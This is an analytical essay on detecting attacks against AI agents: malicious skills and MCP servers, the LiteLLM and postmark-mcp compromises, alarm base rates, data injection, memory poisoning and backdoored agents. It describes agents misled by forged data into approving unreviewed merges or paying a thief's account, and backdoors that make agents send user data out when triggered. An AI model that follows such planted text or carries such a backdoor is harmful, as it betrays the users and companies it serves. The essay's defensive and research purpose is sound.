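Content scanning looks for harmful material in the component itself, regardless of who published it. A code scanner might compare a package's hash with those of known malware, search for scripts that run during installation, or trace whether the program reads a password and passes it to a network function. These checks are possible because code has a fixed grammar and a limited set of operations that can open a file or contact a server.

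A code scanner that traces function calls has none to trace in a written instruction, such as a skill that tells the agent to copy every finished report to an outside address. The instruction has no effect until a model reads it and the agent sends the report with its ordinary email tool. That tool is legitimate and may come from a different publisher, so scanning its code wouldn't reveal the problem.

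The same sentence can also be harmless or malicious depending on who owns the address and what the user wants. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) summarises a paper by Noma Security, another vendor, on how MCP servers and skills differ. A call to an MCP server leaves a record of its inputs and outputs. A skill enters the model's context as text, and its effect depends on the rest of the conversation, so nobody can list all its possible effects in advance.

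Scanners for skills therefore use language models as well as fixed rules. *Technical Report* (2026), an investigation of the skill ecosystem, derived eight threat categories from a manual review of hundreds of skills. Its scanner combines such rules with several language-model judges. These judges are as vulnerable to injection as the ones that screen invoices, and they must assess a skill before knowing what users will ask for. AgentSpy avoids part of this problem by running the skill instead of reading it.

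Snyk, a vendor of security scanners, reports that 534 agent skills (13.4%) had at least one critical problem and 1,467 (36.82%) had a flaw of some kind, which implies a total of about 3,984 skills. The critical category includes exposed secrets, which an honest author can leave in a file by mistake, so a critical problem doesn't show that a skill is malicious.

MCP servers contain both code and descriptions, and a scanner that reads only one can miss an attack that uses the other. In *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier studies for classifying attacks by their visible effects, because this hides how an attack works across a server's components.

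### Four cases against four checks

The table shows what each check should find. It assumes that the company compares signatures and provenance with the publisher it expects. It also assumes that the company pinned a version before anything went wrong, except in the third case, where there was never a clean version to pin.

| Case | Signature | Provenance | Pinned hash | Content scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
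| Someone alters a file after its publisher signs it | Fails | Fails, because the hash differs | Fails | May find the harmful part |
| A thief takes over the publisher's account | Passes if the thief can sign as the publisher | Missing or wrong if the thief bypasses the build; valid if the thief controls it | Blocks the new version until someone accepts it | May find the harmful part |
| The publisher is malicious from the start | Passes | Passes | Passes, because the accepted version is already malicious | The only check with a chance |
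| A remote server changes its behaviour | No file to check | At most describes published code, which may not be the code that runs | Detects a changed description but not changed code | Covers only descriptions and outputs |

The checks differ in how strongly a failure indicates a problem. A signature that doesn't match its file is close to proof that something is wrong, although the cause may only be a damaged download. A pin check fails at every legitimate update. A scanner can miss malicious components and flag harmless ones, and its error rates depend on the components it examines.

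The postmark-mcp case falls between the second and third rows. This npm package let agents send email through the Postmark service, but someone outside Postmark had published it. It worked properly for 15 versions. In September 2025, after its monitoring flagged a change in the package's behaviour, the security company Koi reported that version 1.0.16 had started adding a hidden recipient to every email.

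The same publisher released every version, so a signature would also have been valid for the harmful one. Pinning any earlier version would have kept the harmful one out. The hidden copies would have been hard to detect with a network monitor, because they left through Postmark along with the ordinary mail. The useful signal came from comparing the new version with the old one, which worked only because the old one was harmless.

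A remote server can also change hands. An earlier Ox Security survey covered 15,465 MCP servers on 5,095 hostnames. According to Infosecurity Magazine, more than 100 of the hostnames (over 2%) no longer led anywhere, and some were for sale. A buyer could run a new server at the old address. If the buyer copied the old tool descriptions exactly, their hashes would still match.

### The LiteLLM compromise

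LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs use models from many providers, and many agents depend on it. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. These versions collected passwords, keys and other secrets from the machines they ran on and sent them to a domain that looked like one of LiteLLM's own.

PyPI attributes the attack to a publishing token that leaked through an earlier compromise of Trivy, an open-source security scanner. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a similar account and adds that the project used Trivy in its own security checks.

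A bug in the malware exposed the attack on LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that version 1.82.8 contained a file that ran whenever Python started. The file started Python again, which ran the file again, and the processes multiplied until an engineer's machine crashed. An MCP plugin in the coding program Cursor had brought in LiteLLM as a dependency, without the engineer choosing to install it.

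FutureSearch then found corroborating evidence in the package's version number, which matched no release on GitHub. Someone had apparently uploaded the package outside the normal release process. A monitor could have detected this mismatch automatically as soon as the package was uploaded. A missing attestation would have been less informative, because LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, the PyPI system behind such attestations, only after the attack.

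LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes passed from upload to quarantine, with the first report after 1 hour 19 minutes. PyPI also counts more than 119,000 downloads, which fits its longer figure better. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or roughly 1,500 to 2,000 times a minute. If all 119,000 downloads had happened in 40 minutes, the rate would have been almost 3,000 a minute, well above the usual rate for all versions together. Over 152 minutes, the rate is about 780 a minute. From this, PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations had no pinned version and took the latest one.

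LiteLLM reports that pinned dependencies protected users of its official Docker image. After the attack, the project checked 20 earlier PyPI releases and 20 Docker images by computing each one's hash, scanning it for traces of the malware and comparing its contents with the source code, and found all of them clean. LiteLLM also began signing its Docker images. It recommends getting the public key from one fixed commit (a saved state of the code with its own hash), because an attacker who controlled the repository could otherwise replace the key.

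PyPI also advises using a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any release younger than, say, three days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out both LiteLLM versions and a related malicious release of the telnyx package, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours 42 minutes. A cooldown would also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends combining it with a scanner that identifies the updates a company needs immediately.

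Cooldowns depend on someone else finding the malware before they end. In this case, a user found it after installing the new version within hours of its release. If every user waited three days, the first reports would have to come from researchers who scan new releases, and malware without such an obvious bug might still be there when the cooldown ended. PyPI works with researchers who scan regularly, but it receives 700 to 800 new projects a day. Most of its malware arrives in new packages, whereas this attack put malicious code into an established one.

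### Ox Security's figures on flagged components

Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components (npm packages, PyPI packages, MCP servers and skills) between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports how common two kinds of attack were among the components Ox flagged as suspicious.

| Flagged components | Prompt injection or tool poisoning | Code that runs on installation or import |
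|---|---|---|
| MCP servers | 22% | 16% |
| Skills | 26% | 0% |

Tool poisoning means putting malicious instructions in a tool's description. The percentages are shares of flagged components, not of the 542,207, and the magazine doesn't say how many servers or skills were flagged. Readers therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how likely a company is to encounter a malicious server or skill. The percentages also depend on what Ox's scanner is designed to detect, and Ox sells products meant to counter these threats.

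Ox concludes that instructions have become a more common route than malicious code in some ecosystems. The figures support this only in part. Code that runs on installation or import is only one kind of malicious code. An MCP server's harmful code, for example, may run only when the agent calls a tool, and at least 62% of the flagged servers fell into neither column. The zero for skills is also unsurprising, because skills usually have no installation step. The better evidence for skills is that 44% of the flagged ones contained instructions to send data out, all of which would have been missed by a scanner that looked only for installation scripts.

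In the same study, Ox could identify an owner of the source code for 93% of npm packages but only 70% of MCP servers. It found that 67% of servers ran on infrastructure controlled by the publisher, so nobody else could confirm which code was running. It also found that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. The magazine doesn't specify the denominator for the last two percentages, though the 82% only makes sense as a share of the servers Ox considered malicious.

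If the 82% figure is accurate, pinning would have helped with few of these servers, because a company would have pinned a version that was already malicious. The method that exposed postmark-mcp would have failed for the same reason. But the study began in July, so it would count a server that turned malicious in June as malicious from the first observation. The share that were malicious from their first release could therefore be lower than 82%.

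### Seven attacks and the records they left

When a malicious component gets past these checks, a company has to rely on the records the component leaves as it runs. Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, measured how much of an attack such records reveal. They reproduced seven attacks based on real incidents, on Windows and Linux machines that were also doing ordinary work. Two used PyPI packages with misleading names, and two used npm packages. The other three used a trojanised business program, stolen build credentials and a backdoored model file. None of the attacks targeted an AI agent, but agents load the same kinds of components.

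The researchers collected about 594,000 records from the machines and networks, of which 2,919 (0.5%) contained a known trace of an attack. In one npm scenario, only 51 of 188,270 records did. They then checked how many steps of each attack had left at least one trace.

| What the attacker did | Steps | Visible steps |
|---|---|---|
| Got in | 8 | 8 |
| Ran malicious code | 8 | 8 |
| Set up contact with an outside server | 6 | 6 |
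| Arranged to stay on the machine | 2 | 2 |
| Avoided detection | 1 | 1 |
| Sent data out | 6 | 6 |
| Explored the machine | 6 | 2 |
| Collected data | 9 | 4 |
| Took credentials | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 47 | 37 |

Nine of the ten invisible steps ran entirely in memory, and encryption hid the other. The researchers reached the 79% rate already knowing which packages, addresses and files to look for, but a company under attack usually has no such list.

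They therefore also tried to reconstruct the attacks without one. Fixed rules labelled records as one of five general steps: installation, login or use of a credential, download, outgoing connection, and transfer of data. A program then linked records that were close in time on one machine, or that shared a process, a user, a network session or a pair of addresses. Two consecutive steps counted as connected if a path of at most eight links joined them, and as weakly connected if the later step followed within an hour without such a path. Anything else counted as a gap.

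Of the eight transitions between steps in the reconstructed attacks, four were weakly connected, four were gaps and none was fully connected. Tan and colleagues identify three causes of the weak connections and gaps. Some steps left no usable record. Others left records with nothing in common, such as a process number in one log and only a network address in another. Some records were ambiguous, because a malicious package installs in much the same way as any other.

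In one of the PyPI attacks, the package hid its next stage inside an image and ran it in memory. Even with every available log, the rules detected the installation but none of the three later steps. Adding logs helps only if a new record shows a missing step and shares an identifier with the other records.

Combining logs helped somewhat. The best single log revealed 39% of the expected steps, and all logs together revealed 48%. The paper's summary reports an improvement of about 1.6 times from pairing logs, which compares the average pair (43%) with the average single log (26%). These averages cover slightly different sets of attacks, so the comparison is approximate.

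Tan and colleagues reviewed 14 missing downloads, connections and data transfers by hand. They found that the rules had been too cautious in ten cases and that the evidence was ambiguous in the other four. Better rules might therefore recover more of each attack from the same logs.

The rules may also have picked up some harmless records. Tan and colleagues report perfect precision, but they measured it by comparing the types of step found with the types expected, so an employee's ordinary web connection could count as the attack's connection. In the npm attack with 51 traces, the reconstruction puts the outgoing connection before the installation that should have caused it. One of the gaps lasts 144.8 hours, although such attacks typically finish within a single session, according to the paper.

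Even these incomplete chains reduced the number of false leads. Searching for installations and downloads alone flagged 74 harmless periods as possible attacks. Requiring evidence of later steps cut this to 21 while still flagging all seven attacks, leaving three false leads for every real one.

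## How rare attacks and combined evidence change what an alarm means

Tan and colleagues knew their data contained attacks, but a company may go months without one while its detectors keep raising false alarms. How much the company should trust an alarm therefore depends on both how rare attacks are and how good the detector is.

### From error rates to the meaning of an alarm

The base rate π is the share of all cases that are attacks. If TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, then

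P(attack | alarm) = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are attacks and raise an alarm, and the denominator is the share of all cases that raise an alarm.

Suppose a filter catches 82% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless tool outputs, which is about what Horizon-Labs achieved on AgentDojo in Liu's comparison. If one output in 10,000 contains an attack, a million outputs contain 100 attacks, and the filter flags 82 of them. It also flags 9,999 harmless outputs, so only 0.8% of its alarms are real. If one output in 100 contains an attack, the same filter raises 8,200 real alarms and 9,900 false ones from a million outputs, so 45% of its alarms are real.

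Ignoring π is called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied the calculation to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) and concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in a detector's usefulness. In the example, with one attack in 10,000 outputs, catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.8% to 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 45%.

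### Measured base rates

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) provides the best public count of web pages containing injections. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. At that rate, only about one in 1,500 of the example filter's alarms would be real.

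Their search also shows the base-rate problem in real data. It flagged 20,350 pages, but more than half were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The false-positive rate was only about nine pages in a million, but real injections were just as rare. Google ran a similar scan and reported an "overwhelming number of false positive detections", many in research papers and security articles.

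The rate that a particular agent faces will differ from one in 124,000. The search missed injections with unfamiliar wording, so the figure is too low. But site operators had placed about 81% of the injections, often to keep AI systems away from their content, so attempts to rob an agent's owner were much rarer. The injections were also concentrated on 285 of 24.8 million hosts. An agent that reads job postings on one of those hosts could encounter injections often, while the invoice agent might never visit any of the 285.

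The base rate also has to measure the same event that the detector looks for. When Khodayari and colleagues showed pages containing injections to 13 models, at most 8% of the injections worked, and that highest rate was for smaller models reading plain text. The base rate is therefore much lower for a detector that looks for successful attacks in the tool-call log than for a filter that looks for attempts.

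Security companies publish higher figures, but these often count alarms rather than confirmed attacks. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* states that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, "approaching 1% of everything observed in May". The data comes from Check Point's AI security product, so the company has a commercial interest in the result. It is also unclear what the 1% is a share of, because the accompanying chart plots separate median detection rates for short and long prompts.

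A flag rate *f* can be converted into a base rate only if the detector's error rates are known:

π = (*f* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If Check Point's detector catches 82% of attacks, a 1% flag rate could mean that there were no attacks and the false-positive rate is 1%, or that 1.2% of prompts contained attacks and the false-positive rate is zero. The fivefold rise suggests a change in the number of attacks, the detector, or the traffic. The traffic may have changed because, as Check Point Research notes, agents now put large blocks of outside content into prompts.

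Google's scan is similarly limited as a source of base rates. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google saw malicious injections increase by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The formula needs the share of pages with malicious injections, which can't be calculated from a relative increase without the starting share. Google also sells AI agents and security services, unlike Khodayari and colleagues, who are university and independent researchers.

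Conventional network security gives an idea of how rare attacks affect an alarm queue. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on ordinary intrusions, cites a 2024 study of a security operations centre in which only 0.01% of network alerts were associated with true attacks. This figure is a share of alerts, so it corresponds to the 0.8% in the example, not to π.

### A second detector

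The effect of further evidence is easier to calculate with odds, which are the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack. An alarm multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

LR = P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm | no attack) = 0.82 / 0.01 = 82

With one attack in 10,000 outputs, the odds of an attack before the alarm are 1 to 9,999. The alarm multiplies those odds by 82, giving 82 to 9,999, which is the same 0.8% probability as before. If a second detector of equal quality also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, its alarm multiplies the odds by 82 again, giving 6,724 to 9,999, or a probability of 40%.

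| Base rate | Real, given one alarm | Real, given two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.6% | 87% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 40% |
| 1 in 124,000 | 0.07% | 5% |

Acting only when both detectors raise an alarm catches just 67% of attacks (0.82²). Acting when either one does catches 97%, but produces nearly twice as many false alarms as a single detector.

Two filters that read the same text are unlikely to be independent. Both may flag the same harmless message, such as one about a changed password. Suppose that after one filter raises an alarm, the other also raises one in 90% of attacks and 50% of harmless cases. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. It raises the probability of an attack from 0.8% to 1.5%, instead of to the 40% expected if the filters were independent.

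An access log can add more evidence because its false alarms have different causes from the filter's. Suppose a bill contains instructions for the invoice agent to send its accounting token to a stranger, who then uses the token from another computer. The filter reacts to the bill's wording, and the log shows the token being used from an unfamiliar address. A newsletter that quotes an injection might trigger a false alarm in the filter, but it wouldn't change the address where the agent uses its token.

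The lack of an alert in the access log is much weaker evidence than an alert, because some attacks don't trigger one. If the bill makes the agent pay a stranger directly, for example, the token never leaves its usual machine. Suppose alerts for unfamiliar addresses occur in 10% of attacks and 1% of harmless cases. An alert then multiplies the odds of an attack by 10, but the absence of one multiplies them only by 0.91 (0.90/0.99). A company should therefore not dismiss the filter's alarm just because the access log looks normal.

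### What investigators need to join the records

Two alarms support each other only if they concern the same task. If the invoice agent handles 40 bills an hour, an investigator has to know which bill preceded a suspicious payment. The investigator can look this up if the agent's, tool's and bank's logs all record the same task identifier. Otherwise, the investigator has to match times, and a bank clock that runs two minutes slow can make a payment appear to come before the bill that caused it. Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the technical problems of reporting incidents involving agents.

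The investigator also needs the exact tool outputs that the model read, because a web page may have changed since then and an attacker can remove an injection once it has worked. Component versions may also have changed, so the investigator needs a record of them. After the LiteLLM compromise, for example, a company had to know whether a machine had run version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8. The harness should also send each record to a separate system, where an attacker who controls the agent can't change or delete it.

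Storing these records is risky because they contain invoices, emails and sometimes passwords. Pustozerova and colleagues warn of data leaks and of attacks on the reporting system. They also point out that the EU's AI Act requires operators to keep certain logs for at least six months but doesn't specify which fields to record for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Six months may be too short if an attacker plants material in an agent's memory gradually.

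### AgentTriage

Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTriage*, built a program that joins such records automatically after a run finishes. It uses no language model, so anyone with the same log and policy can reproduce the diagnosis.

1. An adapter for each agent framework translates its events into 13 common types, such as tool calls and memory reads.
2. AgentTriage joins an attempted action to its result only if both carry the same call identifier. An attempt without a result doesn't count as completed.
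3. It selects the latest completed action of a sensitive kind, such as writing a file or sending data, and follows the recorded links back to the text that led to it.
4. It compares this chain with a policy written before the run and reports what happened, citing a log entry for every claim. If a required entry is missing, it reports that the evidence is insufficient.

Ying and colleagues tested AgentTriage on 120 runs from five frameworks, using correct diagnoses supplied by human annotators. In 85.8% of the runs, AgentTriage got the action, its arguments and the outcome right and cited the necessary evidence. A language model that judged the same records scored 68.3%. AgentTriage did worst on TaskWeaver, at 79.2%, which is one of two frameworks that provide no call identifiers, so the adapter has to create them.

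The rule in step 3 could miss an attack on the invoice agent. If a hijacked agent pays a stranger and then the real supplier, the latest completed action is the legitimate payment. AgentTriage, as described, would select that payment and could report the run as harmless. Checking every payment separately would avoid this.

Ying and colleagues did not test how missing records change the results, but one of their examples shows how AgentTriage handles a missing record. An agent wrote text from a user's request into a protected file. The log showed the same text in the request and the file, but no record that the file's text came from the request, so AgentTriage left that link unverified. Leaving a link unverified helps only when the log shows that something is missing. If a script uploads a file and no adapter records the upload, nothing in the log would prompt AgentTriage to look for it.

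### Missing records in ordinary intrusions

APTInvestBench tested the effect of missing records, though on ordinary network intrusions rather than attacks on AI agents. Wang and colleagues reconstructed 56 intrusions from published reports and generated 16.4 million log records, including records of normal activity. For each attacker action, they defined which combinations of records would prove it. With full logs, 70% of the provable actions required at least two records. For ten of the intrusions, the researchers then removed records and counted the actions that could still be proved.

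| Records available | Attacker actions still provable |
|---|---|
| All | 97.3% |
| A sample that keeps or drops related records together | 94.7% |
| Only records from the computers themselves | 85.3% |
| All except those needed to prove one chosen action | 85.3% |
| Only records within each source's retention period | 65.3% |
| Only network records | 37.3% |

Network records prove little alone, but adding them to the computers' records brings a gain of 12 percentage points. Limited retention is more harmful than having no network records, which is a reason to keep an agent's logs longer than the law requires. These percentages don't apply to agents, because attacks on agents leave different records.

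The benchmark also tested eleven language models as investigators. On average, they found sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the provable actions, but their reports cited sufficient evidence for only 25.0%. Among actions that remained provable without the network records, removing those records only lowered the share with sufficient citations from 27.5% to 25.9%. A company that compared only these totals would miss that 35.5% of the actions the models had supported with full logs lost that support, because newly supported actions partly made up for the loss.

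### Blocking, asking a person or only logging

After an alarm, the harness can block the action, ask a person, or let the action proceed and log the alarm. The cheapest response depends on the probability *p* that the alarm is real and on the cost of each error. Let *L* be the loss if an attack goes through, *F* the cost of stopping a harmless task, *R* the cost of a review, and *m* the share of attacks that the reviewer wrongly approves. If the reviewer never rejects a harmless action, the expected costs are

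log only: *pL*  
ask a person: *R* + *mpL*  
block: (1 − *p*)*F*

Suppose a diverted payment costs the company $20,000, while a false entry in a draft ledger costs $10 to undo. Stopping a harmless task costs $40, a review costs $5, and the reviewer approves one attack in ten.

| Action | Chance the alarm is real | Log only | Ask a person | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment that can't be recalled | 0.8% | $160 | $21 | $40 |
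| Payment that can't be recalled | 40% | $8,000 | $805 | $24 |
| Draft entry | 0.8% | $0.08 | $5 | $40 |
| Draft entry | 40% | $4 | $5 | $24 |

For the irreversible payment, a single weak alarm justifies a review, and two independent alarms justify blocking it. For the draft entry, logging is the best response whether there is one alarm or two, provided that someone reads the log before anyone relies on the draft. Sending data to an outsider is also irreversible, even though no money moves, because the company can't make the recipient forget it.

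People review alarms less reliably when there are too many. If the company's agents read 50,000 tool outputs a day and one in 10,000 contains an attack, the example filter raises about 500 false alarms and four real ones. At two minutes each, the reviews would take 17 hours a day, and a tired reviewer is likely to approve more attacks. The approval request also has to show the right details. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) notes that approval prompts were no protection in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, because the malicious description misused a tool that the user had already approved. A clerk who sees only that the agent is about to use the payment tool will probably approve it. The clerk needs to see the account number, where it came from and whether it matches the supplier file.

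The harness can reduce reviews by storing the filter's alarm with the task and asking the clerk only if the agent then proposes an irreversible action. If 2% of the falsely flagged outputs lead to such an action, the 500 false alarms produce about ten reviews a day. The clerk would still see any flagged attack that leads the agent to propose making a payment or sending data out.

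## Attacks that leave weak signals or none

The clerk never reviews an attack that no detector flags. A better detector can help only if the attack changes the records that the detector reads, and some attacks barely change them.

### A limit on every detector

Let *P* be the distribution of records in normal runs and *Q* the distribution in attacked runs. The total variation distance between them is

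TV(*P*, *Q*) = max |*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)|, over all sets of records *A*

Every detector, however complicated, divides the possible records into those that raise an alarm and those that don't. If *A* is the set that raises an alarm, the true-positive rate is *Q*(*A*) and the false-positive rate is *P*(*A*), so

TPR − FPR ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

A detector can distinguish attacked runs from normal ones only to the extent that their records differ. If the distance between the two distributions of records is 0, the detector flags attacked and normal runs equally often. If the distance is 0.1 and the company tolerates a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 11% of attacks.

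The limit on detection depends on which records the detector reads. If a thief forges the account number on a bill, an invoice agent may look up the supplier, open the bill and pay it. A genuine bill produces the same three tool names in the same order, so a detector that reads only tool names cannot tell the two cases apart.

Now suppose the detector also compares the payee's account with the supplier's stored details. If 2% of honest bills contain a new account number and every forged one does, flagging each mismatch gives a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The attack is the same, but the distance has risen from 0 to 0.98 because the detector now has a record to check the bill against.

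*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into seven layers, including memory and tools, and states a related theorem that a control in one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Few thefts stay within one layer, though, because the money or data eventually has to leave through a tool.

### Forged data in an unchanged task

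Data injection is hard to detect because the agent keeps doing what the user asked. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) contrast it formally with instruction injection in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. Let *I* be the agent's instructions, *D<sub>T</sub>* its trusted data (such as the sender's name that the mail program supplies), *D<sub>U</sub>* its untrusted data (such as the body of the email) and *D<sub>A</sub>* the attacker's text. The symbol ‖ means that one text has been added to another.

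Instruction injection: LLM(*I*, (*D<sub>T</sub>*, *D<sub>U</sub>* ‖ *D<sub>A</sub>*)) ≈ LLM(*I* ‖ *D<sub>A</sub>*, (*D<sub>T</sub>*, *D<sub>U</sub>*))

Data injection: LLM(*I*, (*D<sub>T</sub>*, *D<sub>U</sub>* ‖ *D<sub>A</sub>*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*D<sub>T</sub>* ‖ *D<sub>A</sub>*, *D<sub>U</sub>*))

The left-hand sides are identical because the attacker can write only in the untrusted part in both cases, but the right-hand sides differ in what the model wrongly treats the text as. After a data injection, the invoice agent still does the clerk's task, but with the thief's account number.

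Choi and colleagues added 108 data injections to AgentDojo and compared them with 935 existing instruction injections, using an agent based on GPT-5.2. Instruction injections succeeded in 0.0% to 0.7% of cases, whichever defence was in place. The table shows the results for data injections and, where the paper's text reports it, the share of harmless tasks completed.

| Defence | How it works | Data injections that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
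|---|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Scans the text the agent reads | 50.0% | – |
| AlignmentCheck | Compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% | – |
| IsolateGPT | Plans before reading outside data | 40.7% | – |
| Randomised field names | Marks genuine fields with an unpredictable code | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| CaMeL, no policy | Keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% | – |
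| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% | – |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls with rules | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0.0% | 36.5% |

The contrast between 0.7% and 50.0% overstates the difference between the two kinds of attack. Even without an added defence, only 0.2% of the instruction injections worked, so GPT-5.2 had probably learned to resist these familiar texts. The data injections were new, and Choi and colleagues designed them knowing the format the agent uses. New instruction injections would probably have succeeded more often than the old ones.

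The results for individual detectors are stronger evidence. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the instruction injections (34.9%) but none of the 108 data injections, which contain nothing that resembles a command. AlignmentCheck let 94 of the 108 through and referred the other 14 to a human reviewer. It gave the right reason for only one of those 14, so the reviewer would usually have looked in the wrong place.

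Existing records are often enough to reveal the forgery. In one demonstration, Choi and colleagues attacked three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) that were reviewing a proposed code change. Forged text led each agent to proceed as if it had already fetched the code and found it harmless. All three asked the user to approve the merge, but their explanations relied on the forged history. The harness's log would show a merge with no earlier call to fetch the code, which is a strong signal. A detector should therefore use the harness's log rather than the model's account of what it did.

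A payment check can take an email's sender directly from the mail program instead of asking the model who sent it. Randomised field names help the model recognise genuine data. When Choi and colleagues tested six models outside an agent, these names cut the success rate of forgeries in one common data format from 31.3–43.3% to at most 3.0%. They worked less well in the agent, where 28.7% of forgeries still succeeded, mostly because the agent counted forged entries when it processed a whole list, such as a transaction history.

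### Attacks spread over several sessions

Many agents store facts about their users and retrieve them in later sessions. An outsider can exploit this through memory poisoning, in which a document makes the agent save a false memory. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide the attack into three stages, all of which have to succeed:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved)

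For example, a bill might make the invoice agent save a memory that the clerk has approved a new account for a supplier. Weeks later, when the clerk asks the agent to pay that supplier, the agent retrieves the memory and pays into that account.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the writing stage with 700 combinations of a document and a false memory, using attack text that an automated search had improved. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the false memories and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, storing only 15 of the 200 memories meant to influence an agent's actions. In separate tests of the later stages, agents that retrieved a poisoned memory took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

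In end-to-end tests with a separate program that manages memories, the attack changed the assistant's conversation as intended in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases. It succeeded in up to 66% of agent tasks close to the attacker's goal. These rates don't apply to tasks for which the agent never retrieves the memory.

Detectors struggle because neither session contains the whole attack. In the session with the malicious bill, the agent only saves a memory, which is routine. The agent makes the payment in a later session, where the bill is absent and the agent appears to be following the clerk's wishes.

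The best defence is to store each memory with a record of the document and session it came from, and to trust it no more than that document. AgentArmor's rule for combining data from several sources could then extend across sessions. A payment to an account taken from an outsider's bill would fail the check, however long ago the memory was stored. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some existing defences reduce the number of poisoned memories but are unreliable across models and against adaptive attacks. Some agents also rely on a separate program that processes conversations afterwards to write memories, so a check on the agent's own tool calls would not detect the write.

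Such attacks have received little systematic testing. Chu surveyed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests attacks that span sessions or wait for a trigger. One person classified all the papers, so the exact counts are uncertain. Pulipaka and colleagues published their test in May 2026, after the survey's cutoff.

### How weak evidence accumulates

A slow attack may make a change that is too small to detect in a single run and repeat it over many runs. Suppose the invoice agent makes an extra supplier lookup in 10% of normal runs and just under 15% of attacked ones. If a detector uses only whether a single run included the extra lookup, its true-positive rate will be less than five percentage points above its false-positive rate.

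Evidence from many runs can still separate the two cases. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how quickly it builds up:

*D* = Σ *P*(*r*) ln(*P*(*r*) / *Q*(*r*)), over all records *r*

In the example, *D* is about 0.01 nats per run (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). Stein's lemma says that if a company fixes its false-positive rate and examines *n* independent runs, the lowest possible miss rate falls roughly as

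miss rate ≈ e<sup>−*nD*</sup>

For a miss rate of 1%, this gives *n* = ln(100) / 0.01, or roughly 460 runs. At 40 bills a day, the company would need about 12 days.

The lemma describes what happens as *n* grows, so 460 is only a rough guide. With 460 runs in this example, a miss rate of 1% comes with a false-positive rate of about 25%. Reducing the false-positive rate to 1% as well takes about 1,000 runs, or 25 days, and the thief may have finished by then.

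The calculation also assumes that every run in the attacked group contains the change. If the thief interferes with only one run in ten, the average difference shrinks tenfold, and the number of runs needed to detect it rises about a hundredfold. Grouping runs by supplier or by document source can undo some of this dilution, but the company has to guess the right grouping.

Independence fails when runs share a cause. Twenty bills from one supplier may all lead to an extra lookup because they use the same confusing layout. If runs come in groups of *m* and any two in a group have a correlation of ρ, then *n* runs are worth only about

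*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the company would need about 1,330 runs to get the evidence of 460.

Changes that affect every run are worse, because examining more runs makes a false alarm more likely. For example, a new model version might make the agent look up suppliers more often. Runs that draw on the same stored memory aren't independent either. For memory poisoning, tracing one payment back to the document that caused it can provide more evidence than hundreds of runs without that link.

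### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. If none of a company's tests contains the trigger, the model may give the same answers as a clean model, with a distance of 0 between them, however many tests the company runs. The changed Git setting that AgentSpy missed was also dormant, but it was in a file, where a suitable rule could have found it.

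In the 2025 study *Malice in Agentland*, researchers trained agents on recorded runs, some of which paired a harmless-looking trigger with a tool call that sent user data to an attacker. On τ-bench, 100 poisoned runs among about 4,000 were enough to make this backdoor work in 97.1% of tests. With 80 it worked in 1.0%, and with 40 it never worked. The agents succeeded at ordinary tasks about as often as agents trained on clean data, so measuring task performance would not reveal the backdoor.

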